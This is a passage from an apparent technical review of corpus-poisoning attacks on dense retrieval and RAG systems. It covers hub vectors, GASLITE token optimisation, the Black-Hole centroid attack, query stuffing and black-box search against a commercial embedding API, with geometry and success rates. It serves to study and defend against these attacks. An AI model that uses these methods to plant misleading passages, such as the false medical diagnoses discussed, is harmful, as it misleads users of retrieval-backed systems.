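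‖q̄‖² = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

By symmetry, each query then has the same cosine with the mean, and the best cosine that one vector can have with all of them is

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m)

No vector can beat this on every query, because its average would then exceed the maximum.

| Cosine between queries (ρ) | 10 queries | 100 queries | Unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
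| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If 100 query embeddings are perpendicular to one another, the highest cosine similarity one document can have with all of them at once is 0.1, which is far too low for it to rank highly. If each pair of queries has a cosine similarity of ρ = 0.7, the maximum is about 0.84, and adding more queries barely lowers it because it levels off at √ρ.

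An attacker usually has only a sample of queries and hopes the document will also rank highly for similar ones. An unseen query that has a cosine of ρ with each query in the sample has a cosine of ρ/‖q̄‖ with the sample mean q̄. This cosine rises towards √ρ as the sample grows. If ρ is 0, it stays at 0 however many queries the attacker collects.

### Beating the genuine documents

To reach the top k for a query, a planted vector has to score higher than the k-th best genuine document. Average cosine similarity doesn't account for this threshold. Ben-Tov and Sharif start with the share of queries whose threshold the document passes, but replace it with average similarity because their attacker can't see the collection to find the thresholds, and because a count gives an optimiser no gradient. In their tests on single topics, the two measures rose together.

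They can differ when the queries are more varied. Suppose there are 50 queries about gardening and 50 about tax, and the cosine is 0.6 between queries on the same subject and 0.1 between queries on different subjects. Suppose also that the tenth-best genuine document scores 0.7 for every query.

| Planted vector | Cosine with gardening queries | Cosine with tax queries | Queries where it reaches the top ten |
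|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 100 queries | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| Mean of the gardening queries | 0.78 | 0.13 | 50 |
| One mean for each subject (two vectors) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 100 |

The mean of all the query vectors has the highest average similarity to the queries of any single vector, but it doesn't rank highly for any of them. Splitting the queries into groups works because ρ is higher within each group.

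Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best split is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve a classic covering problem. They use k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups around their means. It usually beat the alternatives they tried. On MiniLM with fewer than 100 vectors, a greedy method did better by about half a percentage point, but it needs access to the collection.

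In a crowded embedding space, ρ is large, which helps a planted vector score highly for many queries but also raises the scores of genuine documents. The attack therefore depends on the margin between the two. On E5, unrelated texts have cosines of roughly 0.7. If queries resemble each other about as much, one vector can reach a cosine of about 0.84 with all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif print two example searches on E5 in which the best genuine passages score 0.905 and 0.859, so that vector would not rank first in either.

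Crowding can still let a planted vector outrank the genuine documents. Suppose the queries on some topic have a cosine of 0.3 with each other and the best genuine document scores 0.6. For a large group of queries, the best planted vector scores about √0.3, or 0.55, and loses. Suppose we then add the same perpendicular component to every embedding and rescale to length 1, in proportions that turn each cosine s into 0.7 + 0.3s. The genuine documents stay in the same order, so ordinary searches return the same results as before. But the queries now have a cosine of 0.79 with each other, and the best planted vector scores √0.79, or 0.889, narrowly beating the best genuine document's 0.88.

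### One image for 21,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, turned an image into a hub, an item that ranks highly for many different queries. They studied models that embed pictures, sound and text in one shared space, so that a typed caption can retrieve a photograph. Their main test used 25,000 captions from MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, to search a gallery of 5,000 images. They slightly changed the pixels of an ordinary image to move its embedding towards the mean embedding of 100 random captions.

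On ImageBind, a model that handles six kinds of media, one image made to act as a hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The most successful natural hub ranked first for 102. Across 100 hubs made separately, each ranked first for 85% of captions on average. On three other models, the average ranged from 62% to 98%.

ImageBind's text embeddings are much less crowded than E5's, but the hub still wins because correct images have low cosines with their captions. Two random texts in ImageBind have an average cosine of 0.219, so the formula predicts that the mean caption will have a cosine of about √0.219 = 0.47 with each caption. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. The altered image didn't reach the mean exactly, but its average cosine with the captions was 0.392, still higher than the average of 0.311 between a photograph and its correct caption.

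The formula for unseen queries also explains why the attack needed so few captions. With ρ = 0.219, a single caption used as the target has a cosine of 0.22 with an unseen one. The mean of ten captions reaches 0.40, and the mean of 100 reaches 0.46, just short of the limit of 0.47. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that success levelled off at around 100 captions. Targeting the most central real caption instead of the mean cut the success rate from 85% to 12%, because even a central caption has its own specific content, most of which averaging cancels while keeping what the captions share.

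A single hub does limited damage to a list of results because it takes only one place and moves the results below it down by one. The share of captions for which the correct image ranked first fell from 48% to 11%, but the share with the correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

Searches within one medium were harder to attack. When Zhang and colleagues used bird photographs to search for other bird photographs with ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 88%. They suggest this is because embeddings cluster by medium. Two random images have an average cosine of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for an image and a text, so genuine images are much harder for the hub to outrank when the query is an image than when it is a caption. The top ten was easier to reach than it would be in a larger gallery, because this one held only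 200 images.

Even 5,000 images is a small collection. The 85% probably wouldn't hold in a database of many millions, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close genuine match for each query, which raises the threshold. The result also doesn't carry over directly to text search, where both the queries and the documents are text.

Hubs also work less well when the attacker's sample doesn't resemble what users type. When Zhang and colleagues built hubs from the captions of other datasets and tested them on MS COCO, the success rate fell. Hubs built from video captions ranked first for 36% of queries, those built from descriptions of sounds for 11%, and those built from a bird dataset for 5%.

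Hubs with narrower targets held up better under this change. Grouping the captions by similarity and giving each group its own hub raised those three figures to 91%, 97% and 72%. Hubs aimed at all captions containing a chosen word did less well, since captions that share a word can be about quite different things. In a test where the attacker had the MS COCO captions themselves, a hub aimed at a word ranked first for 29% of the captions containing it, while a hub aimed at a group ranked first for every caption in the group.

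The grouped hubs also reached the top ten for 18% of unrelated captions, compared with less than 1% for the word hubs. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed might therefore choose the word hubs despite their lower success rate.

### Vectors at the centre of a database

The Black-Hole Attack, from Li and colleagues, starts from the stored documents instead of the queries. They found almost no vectors near the mean of a collection or near the centre of each cluster within it. To fill these gaps, the attack sorts the stored vectors into clusters, computes the centroid (the mean) of each, and places malicious vectors very close to it.

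The centre is a good position partly because of how Euclidean distance works. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, which some databases use instead of cosine similarity. The squared distance between a query q and a document d is

‖q‖² + ‖d‖² − 2(q · d)

so, for a given dot product, a shorter document vector is closer. The mean of many vectors is short because the parts that point in different directions cancel.

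Suppose the query and the documents all have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with each other. In a large collection, the mean c has a squared length of about ρ, and its dot product with a typical query is also ρ. Its squared distance from the query is therefore 1 + ρ − 2ρ = 1 − ρ. A genuine document with a cosine of s is at a squared distance of 2 − 2s. To be closer than the mean, it needs

s > (1 + ρ) / 2

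Even if the texts have nothing in common on average, a genuine document needs a cosine above 0.5.

If an index rescales vectors to length 1, the planted vector no longer benefits from being short. Its cosine with the query is then √ρ, and any genuine document with a higher cosine ranks above it.

| Average cosine (ρ) | Cosine a document needs if the centroid stays short | Cosine it needs if the index rescales the centroid |
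|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The difference between the two thresholds is (1 − √ρ)²/2, so rescaling matters a great deal in a spread-out space, where ρ is near 0, and hardly at all in a crowded one, where ρ is near 1. Under raw dot products, the centroid scores only ρ, the same as an average document, because its vector is short, and an attacker would have to lengthen it.

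Li and colleagues prove a version of the Euclidean result for vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. The squared distance between two such vectors is, on average, about twice the squared distance from either to the centre. In a few dimensions, some of the n stored vectors will still happen to lie close together. Such close pairs become rare in many dimensions, because the distances cluster around their average. For the result to hold, the number of dimensions with substantial variation must roughly exceed the logarithm of n. In their simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions it could be the nearest neighbour of every vector.

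Their analysis of rescaled vectors compares the hub's cosine with that of an average stored vector. In the simplified case above, the hub's cosine is higher by √ρ − ρ. This advantage is zero when the vectors share nothing (ρ = 0) or are all the same (ρ = 1), and it peaks at 0.25 when ρ is 0.25. On the HotpotQA collection, Li and colleagues measured an advantage of 0.23 or 0.24 for each of three embedding models. However, the hub has to beat a query's nearest documents rather than average ones, and a bigger collection contains more documents near the query. On real embeddings, the overall centroid was often the nearest neighbour in small databases, but not by the time they had grown to 100,000 vectors. The centroids of clusters of about 100 vectors were the nearest neighbour for more than 84% of vectors by Euclidean distance and more than 74% by cosine at every database size.

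The main attack tests used cosine similarity, so they don't depend on the centroid being short. Li and colleagues planted malicious vectors numbering 1% of each collection, spread over more than 3,000 clusters, and ran 3,000 sampled queries. They used three collections, HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MS MARCO (real web searches), and the open embedding models Contriever, BGE and GTE. Each cell below gives the share of all top-ten places held by malicious results, then the share of queries with at least one malicious result in the top ten.

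| Collection | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77%, 93% | 73%, 94% | 68%, 90% |
| Natural Questions | 53%, 73% | 58%, 80% | 47%, 70% |
| MS MARCO | 55%, 72% | 30%, 46% | 31%, 48% |

These results come from exact search, and three faster, approximate index types gave similar results. Li and colleagues give roughly 80% of top-ten places as typical, but that figure matches only the best results on HotpotQA.

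The attacker also planted a lot of vectors, since one per cent of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages is about 88,000. Clusters most often held between 500 and 1,000 stored vectors, which allows five to ten malicious ones per cluster if the attacker distributes them in proportion to cluster size. The malicious vectors in a cluster are nearly identical, so when one outranks the genuine documents, the others usually do too, and together they can fill the top ten. With a tenth as many planted vectors, the malicious share of top-ten places fell to 41% on HotpotQA and 15% on MS MARCO. The attack relies on planting enough vectors that most queries land near one, rather than on a single document that ranks highly for every query.

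Here too, the malicious vectors took fewer places in the results when genuine documents were closer to the query, which Li and colleagues measured as the query's average similarity to its ten nearest genuine documents. The attack was also less effective on older kinds of vectors, which have only 96 to 128 dimensions. On three datasets of this kind, malicious vectors took between 11% and 26% of the places, though these datasets differ from modern text embeddings in more than their number of dimensions.

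A planted vector works best near the queries, which may be some distance from the centre of the documents. Questions tend to be short and similar in form, so an encoder often puts them in a different region from the passages that answer them. Li and colleagues tested this by building the centroids from public queries written for other datasets instead of the stored documents. The malicious share rose from 77% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 53% to 81% on Natural Questions, but fell from 55% to 39% on MS MARCO.

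On 10 of 14 collections, this version took more than 30% of the top-ten places. Its highest share was 98%, on a set of claims about climate change. It failed on the other four collections, where the queries and documents had similar embeddings. Genuine documents there were already close to the queries, which made them hard to outrank.

### How many vectors does a text collection need?

Ben-Tov and Sharif give the clearest estimate for text search, using the hypothetical attack that inserts ideal vectors directly. To cover a broad range of queries, they sorted 25,000 sample queries from MS MARCO into 100 groups and planted the mean vector of each. They then tested these vectors on about 7,000 queries that the attacker hadn't seen. The 100 vectors made up roughly 0.001% of the collection, about a thousandth of the share used in the Black-Hole Attack.

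The table shows the five models in the study that use cosine similarity. The columns for a single topic, such as iPhones or mortgages, come from the study's text attack, GASLITE, so their values are slightly lower than ideal vectors would achieve. The last three columns give the share of unseen queries with a planted document in the top ten.

| Model | Average cosine of an unrelated statement and query | One document, one topic | Ten documents, one topic | 100 ideal vectors, all topics |
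|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 43% | 70% | 47% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 17% | 45% | 11% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 51% | 79% | 81% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 12% | 38% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | 0.001 | 5% | 27% | 1.1% |

For queries on one topic, a single document ranks highly for about half of them on Arctic and not quite half on E5, while ten documents don't reach half on MiniLM. For queries on all topics, 100 vectors are more than enough on Arctic but nearly useless on MiniLM and aMPNet. A single GASLITE document aimed at all topics reached the top ten for no queries on most models.

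Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated larger budgets and found that coverage keeps growing. Even a thousand vectors would be about 0.01% of the collection. The number an attacker needs also depends on the collection and its queries. With E5, 100 ideal vectors reached the top ten for 85% of queries on Natural Questions and 47% on MS MARCO. With MiniLM, the figures were 5% and 1.3%.

Models that rank by dot product tended to be easier to attack, because a longer planted vector can score higher. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave each ideal vector a length that only 1% of genuine passage vectors exceed. On Contriever, 100 of these vectors reached the top ten for 96% of MS MARCO queries. The Black-Hole Attack reached 72% on the same model family and collection with about 88,000 vectors. The comparison is loose, because the Black-Hole test used cosine similarity and its vectors were averages of documents instead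 of queries. But it does show that the number of planted vectors is a poor guide to an attack's strength unless their position and length are also known.

When the goal is to rank highly for many different queries, an attacker who can only publish text does much worse than one who could use these ideal vectors. On E5, the text attack reached the top ten for 10% of queries, compared with 47% for the ideal vectors.

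### Does crowding make a model easier to attack?

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that among the cosine models, the more anisotropic ones, whose embeddings are more crowded together, tended to be more vulnerable. The main contrast is between E5 and MiniLM. E5 was consistently easier to attack, and about 36 times easier on MS MARCO with 100 ideal vectors. They suggest that an attacker needs more documents to cover queries that spread over a wider region.

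The geometry makes this plausible. A larger ρ lets one vector come close to more queries, and crowding can make a hub outrank competing documents without affecting ordinary searches. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) reports a related pattern in five encoders. The mean cosine between each topic's average query vector and the average of all query vectors ranged from 0.47 to 0.96, depending on the encoder. A large E5 model was the most crowded and MiniLM the least.

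Topics in these models therefore share a direction, so moving a vector towards one topic also tends to move it towards the others. Pathak and Sharma searched for vectors that would rank highly for one topic but low for the others, and found none. They say their results show alignment, but not that alignment is the only cause. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) reports that the shared direction also makes it hard for a defence to tell a coordinated set of planted vectors from a genuine batch of documents on one topic.

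None of this proves that crowding caused the difference in vulnerability between E5 and MiniLM, because the models also differ in size and training. E5 has 109 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 coordinates, while MiniLM has 23 million parameters, 6 layers and 384 coordinates. Size alone can't explain the difference, because aMPNet has as many layers and coordinates as E5 and is as hard to attack as MiniLM. But training could affect both crowding and vulnerability, and nobody has separated these effects. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave finding the cause to future work.

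Five models are also too few to rule out coincidence. Ranking them by the average cosines in the table correctly orders eight of the ten pairs by vulnerability to the 100 ideal vectors. Ranking them by ordinary search accuracy on MS MARCO also orders eight pairs correctly, since E5 and Arctic are the most accurate and MiniLM and aMPNet the least. The models aren't independent either, because Arctic's developers built it on top of E5.

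Arctic is by far the easiest of the five models to cover with ideal vectors, even though its unrelated statements and queries have an average cosine of only 0.166, well below GTR-T5's 0.397. This may be because a hub depends on how similar queries are to each other, while the table compares queries with statements. If Arctic places its queries close together in a region of their own, the table's average would not show it. Directly measuring the similarity between queries, and their margin over the nearest genuine passages, would probably predict vulnerability better than a general measure of crowding.

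Li and colleagues use "anisotropy" differently, to mean that a collection's variation around its mean lies mostly along a few directions. In their theory, this weakens a hub because some genuine documents are unusually close to a query and can outrank the hub. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier conclusion, since a collection can crowd tightly around a common direction and still vary evenly around it, in which case both conditions favour the attacker.

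A better test would vary only how crowded one model's embeddings are, for example by training copies of the model at different temperatures. Li and colleagues did something similar without retraining, by subtracting the average vector from every embedding and rescaling the results. This cut malicious documents' share of top-ten places on HotpotQA from 77% to under 2%, which fits the idea that the common direction helps hubs. But ordinary search also became markedly less accurate, so the change affected more than the crowding.

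## Can a chosen vector be turned into text that the retriever will embed there?

An attacker who can only publish text can usually get close to a chosen vector but not match it exactly. That is close enough to rank first for a single known query. Text is nearly as effective as ideal vectors when the target is a topic, but much less effective than they are for broad queries. The strongest methods use the encoder's weights, although a 2026 test succeeded with only a commercial API.

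### Why the target is hard to hit

A stored vector can hold any numbers, but a text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. Encoders based on BERT typically have 30,522 tokens to choose from, which allows about 10⁴⁴⁸ different texts of 100 tokens. If the embeddings of all these texts were spread evenly over every direction in MiniLM's 384 dimensions, about 10¹⁹⁹ of them would lie within 13° of any given target. That is one text in 10²⁴⁹, so an attacker who guessed at random would have almost no chance of finding one. Real embeddings don't spread out evenly, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that suitable texts exist and are hard to find.

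Small changes to a text can also move its embedding a long way. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) took the top-ranked document for each of a set of queries and replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones. The altered copy reached the top ten for only 10% to 22% of queries, depending on the dataset. They also added random noise to a document's token embeddings and used a neural network to convert the result back into text. That text reached the top ten for at most 5% of queries. The encoder computes a new embedding from the new text, and this may be far from the point the attacker started with.

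The text must also carry the attacker's message. GASLITE, the text attack from Ben-Tov and Sharif, keeps the message fixed at the start of the passage, where readers are most likely to notice it, and changes only the words that follow. In a test on E5 with three topics, a passage with the message reached the top ten for 53% of the attacker's sample queries, compared with 59% for a passage without it, a difference smaller than the variation between topics and runs. The message was only about a sentence long, and the roughly 100 tokens after it probably had more influence on the embedding.

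### A search guided by gradients

GASLITE targets the mean embedding of the attacker's sample queries, or the query's own embedding if there is only one. It starts with ordinary text after the message and repeatedly swaps tokens to bring the passage's embedding closer to the target.

The gradient tells it which swaps to try. An encoder begins by looking up an input vector for each token. The gradient g at one position in the text is the direction in which a small change to that input vector would raise the similarity fastest. If a swap replaces the input vector e_old with e_new, the predicted gain is

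g · (e_new − e_old)

One gradient calculation gives a predicted gain for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The prediction is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so GASLITE runs the encoder on the most promising candidates and keeps the one that scores best.

This scheme comes from HotFlip, a 2018 method that the earlier attack by Zhong and colleagues also used. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE changes it in three ways. It makes several swaps for each gradient calculation, averages the gradient over slightly different versions of the text, and rejects any swap if the passage's tokens would change when it is written out as text and tokenised again. With all three changes, a single passage about Harry Potter reached the top ten for 85% of the sample queries on E5. The figure fell to 81% with one swap at a time, 74% without the tokenisation check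 and 71% without averaging.

Aiming at the mean also saves a lot of computation. A version that compared the passage with every query separately and skipped the gradient averaging reached the top ten for only 7% of the sample queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this mainly to speed, and note that their code gives the version that uses the mean an advantage.

### One query, one topic, any query

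Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their main tests on nine retrievers, using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. For single queries, they compared GASLITE with two much simpler attacks. The message alone, a toxic statement unrelated to the query, never reached the top ten. Query stuffing, which adds the exact query to the message, reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever, but ranked first for only 6% to 84%. GASLITE ranked first every time. Zhong and colleagues' method reached the top ten for almost every query on five of the retrievers, but for only 27% to 73% on the other four.

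The table gives the share of queries with an adversarial passage in the top ten. The last two columns cover only queries the attacker had not seen.

| Model | Similarity measure | Stuffing, one known query | GASLITE, ten passages on one topic | GASLITE, 100 passages on all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 59% | 99.9% | 54% |
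| Arctic | Cosine | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| E5 | Cosine | 59% | 70% | 10% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 31% | 61% | 13% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 45% | 56% | 6% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 57% | 45% | 3% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 33% | 38% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 33% | 27% | 0.5% |

Stuffing leaves a large part of the passage's vector orthogonal to the query. On MiniLM, the stuffed passages had an average cosine of 0.62 with the query, so the orthogonal part of a typical vector was about 1.3 times as long as the parallel part. GASLITE raised the cosine to 0.97, reducing that ratio to about 0.23. On Arctic, GASLITE passages reached an average cosine of only 0.83 but still ranked first for every query, because the genuine passages were further from the query.

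The topic tests covered eight subjects, including vaccines, mortgages and Boston, with 116 to 494 real queries on each. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attacker half of the queries and tested on the rest. GASLITE did worse on the unseen queries that least resembled the attacker's samples, but the pattern across models was the same.

With one passage per topic, stuffing reached the top ten for 16% of unseen queries on Contriever and for none on the other eight models. The likely reason is that when an attacker pastes 100 queries together, the encoder doesn't place the resulting text at the average of their embeddings.

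In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif tried to get an advert for an invented phone to rank highly in searches by people shopping for a real one. The advert presented deleting the owner's most important photos as a selling point, so it didn't deserve a high rank on merit. They added 200 passages promoting real phones to MS MARCO and searched the collection with E5. Ten plain copies of the advert never reached the top ten. Ten GASLITE passages reached it for 76% of unseen shopping questions, about as often as passages that mentioned the iPhone or related terms. The collection held about 115,000 of those passages.

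Broad queries were much harder to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the result for 100 passages as 5% to 20% on most models, but only four of the nine fall in that range. The two Contriever models are far above it, and three cosine models are below it. An operator who uses MiniLM therefore faces a very different risk from one who uses Contriever.

Newer and larger encoders don't seem to be much safer. GASLITE reached the top ten for every known query on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, GTE-ModernBERT and the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella. In the topic tests, the first two were about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine encoders. Stella was slightly more robust, although Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that a search tuned for larger models would do better against it.

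### Longer vectors under the dot product

On models that use the dot product, extra length can make up for a poor direction. A vector twice as long as the query's and 45° away from it scores 1.41 times as much as an exact copy of the query's vector. An attacker who finds text with an unusually long embedding can therefore miss the target direction by a wide margin and still score well.

GASLITE exploits this without special instruction, because a longer vector raises the score it optimises. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that its passages had much longer vectors than genuine passages on the dot-product models, and that the attack succeeded most on the models where its vectors were longest. On Contriever, its passages averaged a score of 3.45 with the target query, compared with 1.41 for stuffing. One passage per topic reached the top ten for over 99% of unseen queries on both Contriever models.

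The attack reached only 29% on ANCE and 25% on mMPNet, which also use the dot product. ANCE ends with layer normalisation, which rescales the output and probably limits how long its vectors can get. mMPNet has no such step, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open what limits the attack there.

They also changed GASLITE to penalise long vectors, and removed any passage whose vector was longer than the longest genuine one. Success on Contriever-MS with ten passages per topic fell from 99.9% to 9.6%. Some of that drop may come from passages whose vectors were still too long, but much of the attack's success on this model clearly depends on vector length. Many earlier attack papers tested on Contriever, so their success rates probably overstate the danger to systems that use cosine similarity.

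### Why pasting in the query works

Stuffing needs no gradients and no knowledge of the encoder, so it's worth asking why it works as often as it does. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, proposed an explanation that they call orthogonal augmentation. Write f(q) for the embedding of the query q, and suppose that the attacker's message p has an embedding nearly orthogonal to it. According to Xian and colleagues, the embedding of the two texts joined together is then roughly

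f(q) + v, where v is orthogonal to f(q)

So the message pushes the embedding sideways and leaves the part along the query intact. The dot product of the joined text with the query is

f(q) · (f(q) + v) = |f(q)|²

which is the score that the query would get against itself. Xian and colleagues stop at the dot product, but the cosine follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The joined vector has length √(|f(q)|² + |v|²), and dividing by both lengths gives

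cos = 1 / √(1 + |v|²/|f(q)|²)

If v is perpendicular to f(q), the tangent of the angle between the joined text and the query is |v|/|f(q)|. Their cosine is therefore 0.89 when v is half as long as f(q), 0.71 when the two are equally long, and 0.45 when v is twice as long. The joined text ranks above a genuine document at angle φ from the query as long as |v|/|f(q)| is below tan φ.

The genuine documents in Xian and colleagues' tests were often far from the query. On Contriever, the five nearest passages from a set of medical textbooks were about 70° away on average, so under cosine similarity v could be up to 2.7 times as long as f(q) and the planted document would still outrank them. On MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, they were between 41° and 53° away, which lowers the limit to between roughly 0.9 and 1.3. In one of the MS MARCO searches on E5, the closest genuine passage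 had a cosine of 0.905 with the query, so the ratio would have to stay below 0.47.

That helps explain why the attack did so well on medical questions. Xian and colleagues made each planted document by putting the message after the query. They tested 225 combinations of three document collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of message, including invented personal details and false medical diagnoses. The planted document reached the top two for 58% to 100% of questions, depending on the combination.

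The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the questions either. When GPT-4 rephrased them, the planted document still reached the top two for 86% to 98% of questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 52% to 85% of questions from MMLU-Med, another set of exam questions.

### Problems with the orthogonal explanation

To check the property, Xian and colleagues joined MedQA questions to three other sets of texts and measured the angle between f(q) and the change in the embedding. The angles averaged 93° to 99° on Contriever and 96° to 99° on MedCPT, which looks like good support for a change roughly perpendicular to f(q).

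But most of the pairs didn't meet the condition that q and p have nearly orthogonal embeddings. On Contriever, the average dot product between q and p was 2.75, 1.53 or 0.43, depending on the set, compared with 2.95 for a question with itself. Only the set averaging 0.43 is close to orthogonal. On MedCPT, the averages ranged from 62 to 84, compared with 89 for a question with itself, so no set is close. If the change is sideways even for similar texts, orthogonality between q and p can't be the cause.

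The angle is also less informative than it looks, because any small change between vectors of equal length is nearly perpendicular to the first. If the vectors are θ apart, the change makes an angle of 90° + θ/2 with the first. Xian and colleagues found that MedCPT's vectors, unlike Contriever's, don't get longer as documents do, so the equal-length case probably fits MedCPT fairly well. Angles of 96° to 99° would then mean that the joined text was only 12° to 18° from the question. Adding p would have hardly moved the embedding, and that is what needs explaining. If an encoder gives every vector a length of 1, the property can't hold exactly unless v is zero, because any nonzero perpendicular change would make the vector longer.

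The measurements are also inconsistent. An angle above 90° means a negative dot product between the change and f(q), but the published averages are all positive. Perhaps they are averages of absolute values.

The attack's failures are harder to reconcile with the theory. On Contriever, which ranks by dot product, biomedical yes-or-no questions from BioASQ scored an average of 4.4 with themselves and 1.02 with their nearest textbook passages. If the message only moved the embedding perpendicular to the question's, each planted document would score about 4.4 and easily rank first. But more than a third didn't reach the top two. Either the message removed most of those documents' score, or documents planted for other questions outranked them.

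Query length is a simpler explanation for some of this. MedQA questions average 177 tokens, so a short message makes up a small part of the joined text, and planted documents reached the top two for at least 95% of them in every combination. BioASQ questions average 17 tokens, and the message can easily be longer than the question. Xian and colleagues also credit long queries for the high success rates on PubMedQA, but by their own figures those questions average only 24 tokens, so length can't explain all of the results. Measuring the cosine between each joined text and its query, for short and long queries, would show how far the message moves the embedding.

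### Changing the embeddings first

GASLITE changes the words and checks the resulting embedding. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues instead change the embeddings, where small steps are possible, and then convert the result into words.

Their attack begins with a real document that already ranks highly. The encoder produces an embedding for each token in the document, and a small network learns to alter these embeddings so that they decode into different words. It also learns to keep them close to the originals, so that the new document will rank about as highly, and these two goals conflict. A second network does the decoding, and it can recover 98% to 99% of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia passages from their embeddings. Training became unstable unless the researchers capped the reward for changing words.

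This isn't the same as turning a stored vector into text. A document of 100 tokens has 100 token embeddings, or 76,800 numbers for a typical encoder, while the index stores a single vector of 768 numbers. The extra numbers make decoding much easier, but an attacker who starts from the mean of many queries doesn't have them. To attack a whole collection, the researchers clustered its documents and imitated the real document nearest the centre of each cluster.

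Their attack also carries no message, since it aims to fill the results with useless text. The attacker needs no sample queries. They tested the attack on SimLM, a retriever trained on MS MARCO, with up to 100 queries from each of six datasets, and compared it with a token-swapping attack based on HotFlip.

| | Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues' attack | HotFlip-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a planted document in the top ten | 32–50% | 45–77% |
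| Queries with a planted document in the top 50 | 51–79% | 54–82% |
| Perplexity | 159–522 | 6,000–59,000 |
| Seconds per document | 97–139 | 137–770 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values mean more natural wording. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues describe their attack as comparable in effectiveness to HotFlip, but HotFlip reached the top ten more often on all six datasets. Their attack is faster and produces text with much lower perplexity, which a filter is less likely to flag, although the text still makes no sense to a reader. The attack probably succeeds less often because the decoder has to choose actual tokens in the last step, and when the retriever embeds those tokens, the resulting vector differs slightly from the one the attacker optimised.

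### Searching without the model's weights

Gradients make the search more efficient, but an attacker can also search by trial and error. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) introduced an open-source toolkit for combining search methods from different fields and used it to attack a commercial embedding model. Using 61 sample queries, they added ten passages to MS MARCO with a hostile message about Harry Potter, and tested on 62 other queries. They used GASLITE for the open model E5-base-v2. OpenAI offers text-embedding-3-small only through an API, so they attacked it with random search, which alters part of the text at random, requests the new embedding and keeps the change if it helps.

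Passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the unseen queries on the two models. The gap is about two queries, so in this test the attacker did roughly as well without the weights as with them. The test covered only one topic, and with 62 queries the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Random search also needs a new embedding for every candidate text, so a longer search means a larger API bill.

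Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared 14 search methods on four embedding models, giving each the same amount of computation. The top three, PAL, MAC and GCG, all came from research on making chatbots ignore their safety training. GASLITE was not among them, although it had beaten GCG in the earlier work. The new test allowed only 30 tokens of added text instead of 100 and ran GASLITE with lighter settings, so the best method may depend on how much text and computation the attacker can use. Methods that got closer to the mean query embedding nearly always reached the top ten more often, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on unseen queries. An attacker can therefore judge a text fairly well from its embedding, before publishing it and without seeing the rest of the collection.

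## Does a document manipulated for one embedding model also rank highly in another?

A document manipulated for one embedding model often ranks highly in another if the attacker wrote it for one known query, but documents aimed at many unknown queries almost never do. Both findings come from tests of planted text. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether subspace projection itself transfers between models. An edited vector copied into another model's index would almost certainly fail.

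### Three things called transfer

Researchers have used "transfer" for three things an attacker can do: rerun the same method on a second model, use one finished text on both models, or convert a finished vector into the second model's coordinates. Strictly, the word means that the same text works on both models without further adjustment.

An attack method can succeed on two models even if the passages it produces for one don't work on the other. Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter attack did about equally well on E5 and on an OpenAI model, but they optimised separate passages for each. The result shows that both models are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that passages optimised for E5 would work on OpenAI's model. Wang and colleagues' projection results on two sizes of E5 also come from rerunning the method on each model.

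A stored vector is harder to transfer between models than a text, because its coordinates have meaning only within one model. Training an encoder determines how its embeddings relate to each other, but not their overall orientation. Applying the same rotation to every embedding preserves all lengths, dot products and cosines, so the search results stay the same. Two models could therefore rank every document identically and still have completely different coordinates.

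In the cactus example, the query's embedding is (3, 4), and the attacker has overwritten the vector for document C, the desert geology page, with a copy of the query's embedding. Suppose a second model produces the same embeddings rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The query's embedding is now (−4, 3), and C's rank depends on which vector the second index stores for C.

| What the second index stores for C | Vector | Cosine with the query |
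|---|---|---|
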